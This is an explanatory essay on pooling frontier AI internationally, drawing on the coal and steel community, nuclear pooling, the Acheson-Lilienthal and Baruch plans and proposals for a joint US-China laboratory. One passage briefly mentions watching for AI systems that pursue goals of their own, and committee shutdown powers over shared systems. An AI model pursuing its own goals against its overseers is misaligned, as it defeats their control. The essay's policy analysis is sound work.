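# International pooling of frontier AI and its effect on strategic value, prestige and rivalry

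## What pooling means and what kind of value it might change

International pooling means placing a technology, or the means of producing it, under the shared ownership or control of several states. European governments pooled coal and steel in the 1950s and uranium enrichment later, and 35 nations run a fusion project together. Researchers have now drafted similar schemes for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The basic question behind these schemes is whether two rivals would still find a dangerous technology worth fighting over if they owned it together. Jean Monnet, the French official who proposed the coal and steel pool in 1950, expected that they would not.

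"Worth fighting over" combines at least four things. Pooling might lower the technology's usable military power, or what each owner's armed forces can do with it. It might shrink one owner's advantage over the other, which can disappear even as both grow stronger. It might take away prestige, also called symbolic value, which is the standing a government gains at home and abroad from being seen to have the technology. And it might weaken the race incentive, the expected gain from getting a capability before a rival, which tempts a state to hurry and cut safety work. Strategic value, the military or coercive advantage a state gains from a technology that others lack or have less of, depends on both the gap between owners and the raw military power.

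These can move in opposite directions. Suppose that country A, working alone, would build an AI system able to disable ten of an enemy's power stations, and country B would build one able to disable six. They merge their programmes, and the larger joint budget produces a system that can disable fourteen, which both may use. A has lost its lead of four, but both partners are more dangerous and any third country is worse off. B's president gains prestige from opening the world's most advanced laboratory, while A's president has to share the credit. Neither partner has much reason to beat the other to a better system, but each has a new reason to hurry, because whichever seizes the laboratory first will have the system that can disable fourteen stations, while the other will have only what it can rebuild at home. (Seizing the laboratory, or copying the pooled assets in order to continue alone,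 is called breakout.) If a treaty clause also forbids attacks and inspectors can enforce it, usable power falls too.

### Forms of pooling

Much depends on what the partners share. The nuclear industry has the longest experience with pooling. In *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, described options ranging from supply guarantees that involve no ownership, through converting national plants into multinational ones, to building new plants jointly. Pooling of AI can usefully be divided into four levels.

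The lowest level of pooling is shared access, in which one state or company keeps the plant and promises others the product. In the nuclear version that the IAEA group considered, operators of enrichment plants would guarantee capacity to a state that had agreed not to build its own, in case its usual supplier refused service. No know-how spreads, although somebody has to pay for idle capacity. The AI equivalent is a promise that foreign users may query a model over the internet without receiving the model itself.

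With shared equity, partners invest in an enterprise and own part of it, but need not work in it. Eurodif, the French-based enrichment company, enriched uranium in only one country and sent the product to the partners who had helped finance it. These partners received fuel but no technology, which the IAEA group considered a strength.

Joint production goes further, since the partners run the work together. Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, has commercial managers and a separate joint committee of governments. The group considered a breakout in which the host country expels the foreign staff, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs the plant without international control. It judged that close oversight of technology and staff, combined with a division of expertise between the countries, could make this extremely difficult.

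Exclusive joint control adds a ban on the same work everywhere else. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project of this kind to build AI that could do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The project's members would ban all frontier training runs outside it.

The ladder is a little too simple, because a country could have to give up its own programme in return for something much weaker than joint control. The IAEA group thought that a state wanting the agency's supply guarantee would probably have to stop enriching uranium itself. Forethought similarly proposes offering non-members cheap, restricted access and some equity if they stop training frontier models.

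Ownership of the project is also separate from physical custody of its assets and control over their use. Under the Forethought proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founding members 15% between them, and countries that keep to the rules 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to further countries and to companies, but companies would get no vote. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and every founding government would hold kill switches. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing the model weights or deploying a system would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could not lawfully do either alone. Whether it could do so unlawfully would depend on who has custody, and designers have several methods in mind for making custody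 joint.

### Goods that run out and goods that copy

What a departing partner can take with it depends on the asset. Economists call a good rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it.

| Asset | Rival? | Excludable? | What a departing partner can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tonne of steel | Yes | Yes, with a fence | Its share of the tonnage |
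| A kilogram of enriched uranium | Yes | Yes, with guards and careful accounting | Its share by weight, or whatever is on its soil |
| A chip | Yes, hour by hour | Mostly, though smugglers get some through | The chips on its soil |
| A file of model weights | No | Only by secrecy or encryption | A complete copy |
| A researcher's know-how | The knowledge no, the working hours yes | Poorly once people move | Whatever its own staff have learned |

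A chip is close to steel in this respect. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and one worry was that this would leave fewer chips for American customers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, and treats the effect on American buyers as depending on where chip supply is tight. The same question doesn't arise for a file, because it can be copied without leaving fewer for anyone else.

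Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Copying them takes nothing away from the original, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Weights are also hard to protect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that without government help it may be impossible to stop a motivated state from stealing them. But every running copy of a model uses computing power, or compute, which consists of the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI. Two governments that share a data centre can both own the whole model, but they cannot both use all of the centre's compute at once. Inference compute, the portion that runs finished models, is therefore scarce even when the weights are shared.

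Know-how is a difficult case because some of it leaves with the person who has it and some stays in an organisation. Where skilled people choose to work can change. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) gives stealth fighters as an example of organisational know-how. So much of the skill has accumulated in the American military's collective memory that a rival could not get it by buying licences, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. A partner that supplies money but no engineers would learn little of this organisational know-how.

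If partners in a pool of AI weights fell out, each could therefore keep a complete copy, unless someone had locked the file, whereas partners in a steel pool would have to divide the steel. Any advantage one AI partner had over the other may well disappear, but the total amount of usable power in the world would have grown.

### What makes a good strategic

Plenty of militarily useful things are not worth a quarrel between governments. Ding and Dafoe's explanation is a product of three factors:

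strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or risk that firms and individual branches of the armed forces don't take into account, so the state has to. Nationalization is the degree to which that benefit or risk falls on one nation rather than on its rivals as well. Ding and Dafoe call such effects "rivalrous", meaning between nations, which is different from a rival good in economics. A file of weights can be non-rival in the economic sense and still give its owner's country a lead. The three factors are multiplied, so if any of them is zero, the product is zero. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so it scores low on externality and is not strategic.

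The externality can arise in three ways. Some assets have high barriers to entry that build up over time, such as aircraft engines, where Chinese firms still lagged behind the leaders despite state support. Others, like nineteenth-century railways, bring benefits to the whole economy, which no single builder can collect. Supplies of a third group can be cut off. Chile supplied almost 80% of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and during the war the British blockade kept them from Germany's explosives industry. Oil and computer chips combine all three.

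Frontier AI fits the scheme fairly well. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, which is a barrier to entry. They also expect frontier models to underpin a substantial part of economic activity. They fear that states without a frontier model of their own must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their owners can restrict or withdraw, or hold back from using such systems and grow weaker.

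In the formula's terms, pooling can spread the gains from a technology but has no obvious way of making it less important. ITER, the 35-nation fusion project, scores high on importance and externality in Ding and Dafoe's table, since any competitor would face enormous barriers, but zero on nationalization because the gains will disperse across countries. A guarantee of access affects a different factor by making a cut-off less likely. Neither measure helps a state left outside much, and a pool among allies could widen the gap between them and everybody else.

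Goods can also become less strategic without any pooling. Ding and Dafoe class steel as no longer strategic from the 1990s, some forty years after Monnet's proposal. They attribute this to production methods having become standard and easy to spread. Uranium ore also became less strategic once prospectors found that it was plentiful and widespread. Anyone who credits a treaty with making a technology less strategic has to rule out this sort of change first.

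### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

The United States is far ahead of China in AI compute, and both are far ahead of everyone else. A November 2025 paper by Abecassis and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, put the American share of world AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The American and Chinese figures come from a May 2025 count of known computing clusters by Epoch AI, a research organisation. A newer estimate, listed under October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and domestic production instead. By this estimate, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

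Because the method changed, the drop from 15% to 10% is not evidence of a Chinese decline. The cluster count in particular misses a lot, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound. Abecassis and colleagues' chart of world compute for October 2025 shows China with the equivalent of 231,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The smuggled chips alone would come to almost three times the chart's figure for China, which suggests how low the bound may be. China would still trail the United States, but an agreement that allotted shares by compute would begin with a dispute over the baseline.

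Ownership of AI compute is more lopsided than its location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. A government that wanted to pool "American AI" would therefore have to deal with the developers for the weights and know-how, and often with other companies for the chips.

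Two kinds of evidence suggest that these assets matter militarily. One is developers' own risk assessments. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most advanced closed models had reportedly passed the national-security risk thresholds at which strong protection of the weights becomes necessary. They also predict that leading states will gain AI-enabled cyber operations that make conventional defences obsolete. The other kind of evidence is government policy. Ding and Dafoe describe American export controls, which cover advanced AI chips, as based on military end uses and users. Even under the relaxed rule of January 2026, each sale of H200s to China requires a licence, decided case by case. Smuggling on the scale that Epoch estimates is weaker evidence, since commercial demand could account for it. The licences and thresholds reflect what officials and developers believe the systems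 could do in hostile hands. They do not measure usable military power, but the belief is enough to create an incentive to race.

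## The view that owning a technology with a rival ends the rivalry over it

The most hopeful view of pooling is that two governments will stop competing over a technology once they run it together. Monnet expected this of coal and steel. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose such a lab and expect something similar of frontier AI. They compare AI with nuclear weapons and don't mention steel, but their reasoning is close to Monnet's.

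### Monnet's "malign prestige"

Monnet (1976), in *Mémoires*, traced the quarrel between France and Germany to the historical borders that divided their coal and steel basins. The basins complemented each other and lay in one triangle of land. In the industrial age, the borders became obstacles to trade and then front lines. Neither people felt safe unless it owned all the coal and steel, and therefore the whole territory. War settled the dispute only until the loser was ready to take revenge.

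Monnet thought coal and steel mattered so much because they were the key to both economic power and the arsenals where countries made their weapons. This gave them enormous symbolic meaning, which he compared to that of nuclear energy in the 1970s. He believed that merging them across borders would remove their "prestige maléfique", or malign prestige, and turn them into a pledge of peace.

In Monnet's argument, steel had prestige because it was useful. A steelworks could supply both railways and artillery, and it still could after a merger. His conclusion therefore holds only if the merger changed whom a government could threaten with its steel. If Germany could not use the Ruhr's furnaces against France without French officials noticing and objecting, the furnaces could remain just as useful without being frightening. Monnet added that people had since forgotten steel's old symbolic meaning.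 That is consistent with his theory, but equally consistent with steel having lost its glamour for other reasons.

The plan also solved some immediate problems. Piodi (2010), in *From the Schuman Declaration to the birth of the ECSC*, a history from the European Parliament's archives, describes French alarm in 1947, when German steelmakers were leaving none of the Ruhr's coking coal for steelmakers elsewhere in Europe. French officials had tried to delay Germany's recovery, but the United States wanted a stronger Germany in the Western bloc. The Allies were due to meet in London on 10 May 1950 to discuss raising German production, and the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, did not know what position to take until Monnet's plan gave him one.

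Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, had good reasons to accept it. An international authority already controlled the Ruhr's coal and steel, and West Germany would have much more say in the new organisation. West Germany was therefore giving up less than it might appear, because it did not fully control the industry it was pooling.

### How the pool was meant to make war impossible

Schuman (1950), in *The Declaration of 9 May 1950*, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation open to other European countries. He said the resulting solidarity in production would make war between the two "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". This claim is stronger than Monnet's and different in kind, because it concerns what a country could physically do rather than what coal and steel meant to people. Two governments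 might well stop seeing each other's steel as a threat and still be able to build tanks.

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* in April 1951. It contains the provisions through which a common authority was supposed to make war impossible. One can reconstruct five steps from them.

The first is an authority that no government can overrule alone. The High Authority had nine members, no more than two from any country, who could not take instructions from any government. They decided by simple majority, so neither the two French members nor the two German members could block a decision by themselves. Their decisions were binding in every detail.

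The treaty also required equal terms of supply. It abolished customs duties, import quotas and subsidies for coal and steel within the Community. Sellers had to publish their prices in the form the High Authority required, and could not charge foreign buyers more for a comparable purchase. Railways could not set freight rates based on a load's country of origin or destination. A French steelmaker could therefore buy Ruhr coal on the same terms as a competitor in Essen, so France had less to gain from moving the border.

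Thirdly, each side could see what the other was doing. The High Authority could demand information from companies and send officials to check it, with the same powers as the host country's tax inspectors. A company that evaded its duties or knowingly gave false information risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The High Authority could also require companies to submit their investment plans in advance. If a German firm planned a suspiciously large armour-plate mill, an institution with two French members could ask to see the plan before construction began.

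These rules made it harder for one country to mobilise alone. Rearmament takes a lot of steel quickly, so it is likely to cause a shortage. In a serious shortage, the Council, which had one minister from each government, had to agree unanimously on who should get how much. If the ministers failed to agree, the High Authority would divide the coal and steel among the member states according to their consumption and exports, wherever the mines and mills were. West Germany therefore could not lawfully keep the Ruhr's output for itself. It also could not quietly pay for extra mills, because a company whose project depended on forbidden subsidies could use only its own funds to carry it out.

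Finally, the partners would lose benefits if the arrangement ended. The High Authority could borrow money and tax production at up to 1% of its average value, or more if two-thirds of the Council agreed. It lent money to companies for modernisation, helped retrain workers who lost their jobs to new machinery, and could pay for research whose results were open to all interested parties in the Community. Managers and trade unions in all six countries would have their own reasons to keep the arrangement going.

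The High Authority could impose production quotas in a slump with the Council's agreement, and could fix minimum or maximum prices after consulting the Council. It could also forbid cartels and break up mergers it had not authorised, which mattered in an industry that many people regarded as Germany's armoury.

All this falls well short of making war physically impossible. The treaty allowed the institutions to intervene directly in production only when absolutely necessary, and it did not change who owned the companies. On the ladder of pooling, the six states shared access and some control but no equity. None of the treaty's hundred articles forbade a member to make weapons from steel. Even in a shortage, each government was responsible for distributing its national allocation at home. If a state broke the rules, the High Authority could record the breach and set a deadline for correcting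 it. After that, with the backing of two-thirds of the Council, it could withhold payments or let the other members take protective measures. If these measures failed, it could only bring the matter back to the Council.

A government that had already decided on war would hardly care about losing its payments. The treaty's protection came earlier, because it would have made preparing for war slow, expensive and difficult to hide. "Materially impossible" is best read as an exaggeration of this.

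### Mitrany, Haas and the question of regions

The idea that states can build peace through practical tasks is older than the Schuman plan. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar in Britain, set it out in *A Working Peace System* (1943), the classic text of functional integration. According to this theory, states that jointly run a specific technical or economic task come to have less reason and less ability to fight. Mitrany wanted the task to determine the shape of the organisation, so railways could be run by continent, shipping across oceans, and aviation worldwide. Governments would hand over a little authority with each task, without ever needing a grand debate about sovereignty.

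Mitrany (1948), in *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, complained that reformers would rather fight over a theory than work together on a problem. His confidence in such cooperation came partly from studying how governments managed economies during the First World War. Ashworth (2005), in *David Mitrany and South-East Europe*, writes that war government had shown how political organisation could bridge the gap between social action and private property. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community was a peacetime example, since it regulated mines and mills it did not own.

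In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the American political scientist Ernst Haas used the Community's first years to study how politicians, trade unions and business associations shift their loyalties, expectations and political activity towards a new centre. His best-known idea is spillover, the claim that joint management of one sector creates pressure to manage related sectors jointly. For example, the treaty banned discriminatory freight rates on coal but left most transport policy to national governments, so anybody who wanted coal to cost the same throughout the Community soon had a reason to want a common transport policy as well. Spillover does not require anyone to be committed to peace or to Europe. The German Social Democrats first opposed the Community and later supported further integration, and Haas explained such changes by what the groups expected to gain.

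| | What drives cooperation onwards | What it should or will lead to | Is a regional authority desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monnet | Deliberate political steps, beginning with one limited sector | A European federation | Yes, as the first step |
| Mitrany | The practical needs of each task | Many separate agencies, as wide as their tasks require | Only where the task itself is regional |
| Haas | Organised groups and officials pursuing their interests | A new political community above the nation states | He treated it as something to explain, and expected a successful one to grow |

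Mitrany worried that a regional federation would be a new and larger state with its own border and outsiders. A union that ended the rivalry between France and Germany might then start another between Europe and somebody else. Monnet accepted that risk. In his declaration, Schuman described the pool as a first step towards a European federation, though he also offered the pool's production to the whole world without distinction.

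The disagreement matters for AI because it affects who should be in the pool. Mitrany's reasoning favours including the main rivals, wherever they are, rather than only friendly states. Haas's reasoning is harder to apply to the United States and China, because it depends on parties, unions and companies being free to lobby a new central institution and press their governments to go along. China's political system leaves little room for that.

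### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

Goldstein and Salib start from the danger of the race. The winner might gain unassailable military dominance, and the loser might face annihilation if war followed. A country falling behind might also attack the leader while it still could. They think both countries would be better off getting transformative AI at the same time, which would preserve the existing balance of power.

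Goldstein and Salib do not expect arms control, the usual way to stop a race, to work for frontier AI. When the United States and Russia agreed to limit their nuclear forces in the New START treaty, each could spend the savings on things like housing or hospitals. Economists call this the choice between guns and butter, but a general-purpose technology is both. The frontier model that might win a war might also cure diseases and make its owners rich, and Goldstein and Salib expect the civilian uses to be more important. They call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because a country that gave up frontier AI would also give up these civilian benefits.

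Rivals could also end an AI race by sharing models. Giving a rival an equal nuclear arsenal would be enormously expensive, but a leader in AI can send its rival a copy of its model, and the rival catches up at once. If the leader always shared its newest model, neither side could gain a decisive military advantage from having the best one, so neither would have a reason to race.

Nobody would believe a promise to share, since either government could secretly develop a better model and send its rival an inferior one. The recipient would have no obvious way to tell, because a second-best model from a leading country still looks impressive.

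Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China share the work of developing AI itself. They imagine a merger of a leading laboratory from each country, for instance OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name "OpenSeek". It would recruit the best researchers from both countries by offering the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the most resources. Both governments would channel their AI investments into it, so it could quickly gather the world's largest stock of computing power. Leaks of ideas between Americans and Chinese would be welcome, whereas Silicon Valley companies worry about ideas leaking to competitors at house parties.

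The joint laboratory has to be the best in the world, which is the most demanding part of the proposal. If it were only the third best, each government would still have to worry that the best one was working for the other side. As long as the joint laboratory is at the frontier, each government knows that its access puts it at the frontier too.

The laboratory would train one base model and produce an American and a Chinese version, adapted to each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute roughly equally. A country with the same model as its rival but 10,000 times less compute could run only one copy for every 10,000 of its rival's. Equal files would then mean very little. (The split is also a small case of spillover, except that the second sector has to come into the bargain on the first day.)

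Goldstein and Salib also expect a joint laboratory to be safer. It would have less reason to hurry, so it could develop new systems more responsibly and watch for systems that pursue goals of their own.

Much of this is plausible if both countries put their best work into the laboratory. But it would preserve the balance of power only between the two partners, and third countries would be worse off, as in the power station example.

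### One system with two owners

Giving each country its own version avoids the awkward question of whose wishes an AI system would follow if two governments shared it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has worked on this question with several co-authors.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that the design of AI systems can encourage a race. If a powerful system can take direction from only one party, every party has some reason to get it first and decide how to use it. Engineers could reduce some of this pressure by designing systems that accept the beliefs and values of several parties.

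They see another benefit in shared control. One government might risk the whole world's safety for a political aim that matters only to itself. A second government with a say would share the first's interest in public safety but not in that aim. They suggest that each member of a governing committee could have the power to start a shutdown. But they also warn that institutions that depend on each other can fail together, that committee members can talk each other into a mistake, and that nobody may feel responsible for a problem everybody knows about. The designers of a joint laboratory would therefore have to work for its safety advantage.

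Joint ownership can help only if the owners agree to share. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy a very powerful system together. If the joint system isn't attractive enough to both, or if the bargaining becomes too complicated, they will build separate systems and never have to decide whose values a joint one should serve. So it matters how much each nation stands to gain from the joint system.

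The obvious deal gives each owner a fixed weight. If U₁ and U₂ measure how much the two owners value an outcome, the system maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, and the governments negotiate over w₁ and w₂. This approach goes back to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Critch showed that when the owners disagree about the facts, both can expect to do better under a different arrangement.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the problem with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. They could instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Based on her own beliefs,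 Alice would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob would also expect 27 based on his, so both prefer this plan to sharing.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it always cuts the cake in half. Below one third it never gives her the whole cake, and above two thirds it never gives Bob the whole cake. The robot has to change the weights as it learns. Critch and Russell prove that a policy which cannot be improved for one owner without hurting the other must have this form:

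priority of owner j = wⱼ × Pⱼ(what the system has observed, given its actions)

Pⱼ is the probability that owner j assigned to those observations in advance. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. In effect, the robot settles a bet between its owners. When both owners have the same beliefs, the P terms are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

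Governments often disagree about the future, and that disagreement could help them negotiate. Suppose Washington expects a joint system's first breakthroughs to come in medicine and Beijing expects them in energy. A deal that gives more of the system's time to whichever government turns out to be right could look better to both than an even split.

But one owner will lose the bet, and the benefit Critch and Russell describe depends on both owners keeping to the contract afterwards. Their model doesn't let the owners interfere once the system is running. In their example, Bob can do little once Alice has eaten the cake, but a government that loses can seize the data centres on its soil. The bet would also undo the equal division of compute on which Goldstein and Salib rely for security. An agreement that attracts both sides in advance may therefore be less stable afterwards than an even split.

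### From a steel mill to a file

Governments can take most of Monnet's steps with AI. Two of them can sign a treaty that gives a joint board binding powers. Equal terms of supply are easier to arrange than with coal, because both governments can receive an identical file without freight charges. The common gains could be much larger than those from a coal mine. The board could in principle also allocate inference compute, which is scarce, much as the High Authority was to allocate coal in a shortage.

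The political starting point is less favourable than it was for coal and steel. West Germany gained influence over its own industry by pooling it, whereas the United States would be sharing a large lead in compute that it alone controls, and would want something substantial in return. Prestige is also a difficulty, because Monnet hoped that merging coal and steel would make them less glamorous, while Goldstein and Salib want researchers to see the joint laboratory as the most impressive place in the world to work.

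A joint AI laboratory would give governments only part of the visibility that the European Coal and Steel Community gave its members. The Community's High Authority could inspect every coal and steel company in the European territory of six countries. Staff at a joint laboratory would know what happens there and might notice if a government recalled its best people, but they would have no right to inspect a military data centre elsewhere.

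Joint ownership of an AI model would not remove either country's ability to mobilise alone, so that step of the argument fails. A country that diverted steel to its arms factories would leave its partners short, and they would notice. Copying a model leaves nobody short, so a country could take a copy to a secret site and keep training it there unnoticed. Both sides in the joint laboratory would therefore still be able to mobilise alone, and the argument holds only if neither has anything to gain by doing so.

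Joint ownership ends the rivalry only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of every secret programme, including one that starts from the laboratory's own latest model. Suppose the joint laboratory improves its model by 10 points a month on some capability scale. A secret team copies today's model and adds 20 points in three months. By then the joint model has gained 30, so the team is 10 points behind and has wasted its time. If the team had added 40 points, it would be 10 ahead.

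The problem is worse if the secret team has discovered a method that improves any model, rather than improving just one. Suppose the method adds 5 points to a model within a week. Because the joint laboratory shares a new model every month, the team can apply the method to each one and keep a small lead for as long as the secret lasts, however quickly the laboratory advances. Whether 5 points would matter in a war depends on the technology, but the possibility that they would can be enough to start a race.

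Goldstein and Salib's proposal protects against secret teams mainly through scale. If both governments put nearly all their talent, money and chips into the joint laboratory, a secret team would be small and would probably discover less. But the proposal does not ban other laboratories, so the US government would have to commit its own budget and also bring in the companies that own the chips.

A smaller version of the original credibility problem also remains. A government that might have sent its rival an inferior model can instead send its second-best researchers to the joint laboratory and keep its best ideas at home. The laboratory could still top every public ranking, because a better secret model would not appear in any of them.

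## The view that sharing works only if separate national work is banned

According to this view, sharing a technology through a joint project lowers its strategic value only if nobody is allowed to build a better system elsewhere. The simplest way to stop a secret programme from overtaking the joint laboratory is to ban all other programmes. Five American consultants developed an early version of this argument about the atomic bomb in 1946.

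### Why inspecting national programmes would not be enough

In January 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its State Department needed a plan to put before a new United Nations commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the work to a board chaired by David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric.

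Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered the obvious plan, in which governments promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they comply. They wanted any system to include inspection, but agreed unanimously that it would fail as the main safeguard.

One reason was that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps. A government could legally run a large atomic industry, and inspectors would have to work out what it intended to do with the product.

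The job would also be enormous and unpleasant. The board's report, known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, estimates that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. It also doubted that good engineers would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith.

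The board gave most weight to rivalry. As long as each country had its own plants, each would fear that the others were cheating, and that fear would give it a reason to start a secret programme. Even governments that had signed the treaty sincerely might therefore break it.

### Making the mine itself illegal

The board's solution was to change what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, and only it could lawfully run uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. A national uranium mine would then be illegal whatever its purpose, so an inspector who found one would not need evidence of what the owner planned to do with the ore.

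Banning separate national work requires a bottleneck, which for atomic energy was uranium. It is the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, and the board believed that rich deposits formed only under special geological conditions. The board admitted that control would be far harder if people could get atomic energy from something like clay, as one official had reportedly predicted.

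The board called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. Prospecting for uranium therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is a long way from having a bomb. So did research on atomic explosives, which the Authority would therefore do itself.

Governments and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors under licence. The board also counted some large power stations as safe, though with less confidence. These would have to burn "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive that makes it useless for a bomb until somebody removes it. A government that diverted the fuel from one of these stations might need two or three years to make a few bombs. About half of atomic power would still come from the Authority's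 own dangerous plants, which were needed to make fuel for the safe stations.

Doubts about the dividing line soon arose. On 9 April, less than two weeks after publishing the plan, the Department of State (1946) issued a press release responding to public questions about denaturing. By June the American negotiator was telling the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. The board had expected the line to move and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it as knowledge advanced.

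This was one reason for the Authority to own plants instead of just licensing them. An inspector cannot look for a process he has never heard of, so an agency that only inspected would soon fall behind. An Authority that designed reactors and searched for ore would know at least as much as anybody trying to deceive it. It would also attract better staff, and its engineers could advise a national power station and inspect it on the same visit.

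Secret programmes would still be possible. The board thought that a government could hide one site, but not everything it needed to mine ore and turn it into a useful number of bombs. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let the Authority in.

### If a member seizes a plant

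The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries in which they stood. The board thought that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* instead proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized the reactors on its soil, its rivals would have similar reactors on theirs. Everyone would recognise the seizure as a sign of war, and the country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the war's outcome. The Authority would also keep stockpiles small and, where practical, denatured.

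This would have reduced the military power governments could use, because none would have had bombs ready. But it would also have given countries without an atomic industry the means to start one by force. Countries would have been balanced because they had equal head starts, and that balance would have depended on the year of warning.

With frontier AI, the other members may have less than a year to respond to a seizure. A government that seized a data centre holding an unlocked copy of the joint model could run it the same day. Other members with their own data centres and copies could do the same, but they might have very little time to notice the seizure and decide what to do.

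### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as the American delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority, though he spoke of "managerial control or ownership" where the board had insisted on ownership. He also kept the spreading of plants, and his main addition was punishment for violations.

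Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union and the United States, could veto its own punishment. Baruch proposed that no state should have a veto over atomic violations. He thought a country might have a bomb 12 months after seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

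Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original plan as relying on openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment. The board had treated a seizure mainly as a warning, after which other governments would decide what to do. Baruch tried to commit them to a response in advance. A firm commitment should deter cheating better, but the Soviet Union would have had to accept punishment by a majority it did not expect to belong to.

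On 19 June, Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative, which the United Nations issued as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require governments to destroy existing stocks. They would have had three months after ratification to do so. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so it would have disarmed first. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto over whatever controls followed.

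Gromyko did not oppose sanctions as such. He told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose them, according to the N.Z. Press Association's 31 July dispatch, *Atomic Energy Control*. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. He concluded that governments should trust each other. Lilienthal's board had also thought that inspection could not provide security by itself, but it concluded that governments should give up their plants.

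On 30 December 1946 the United Nations commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, a cable about the final debate, reports that the Australians suggested the two opponents abstain and list the passages they disliked. After lunch the Americans pressed for a vote. Gromyko had repeated his demand for an early ban that morning, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, but the majority wanted to include the ban in a wider treaty on control.

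The majority could not make the plan work without the Soviet Union. By the time the UN Security Council debated the matter on 22 June 1948, the United States was proposing to suspend the commission's work. In November the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with the Soviet Union voting against it. On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off its first atomic explosion.

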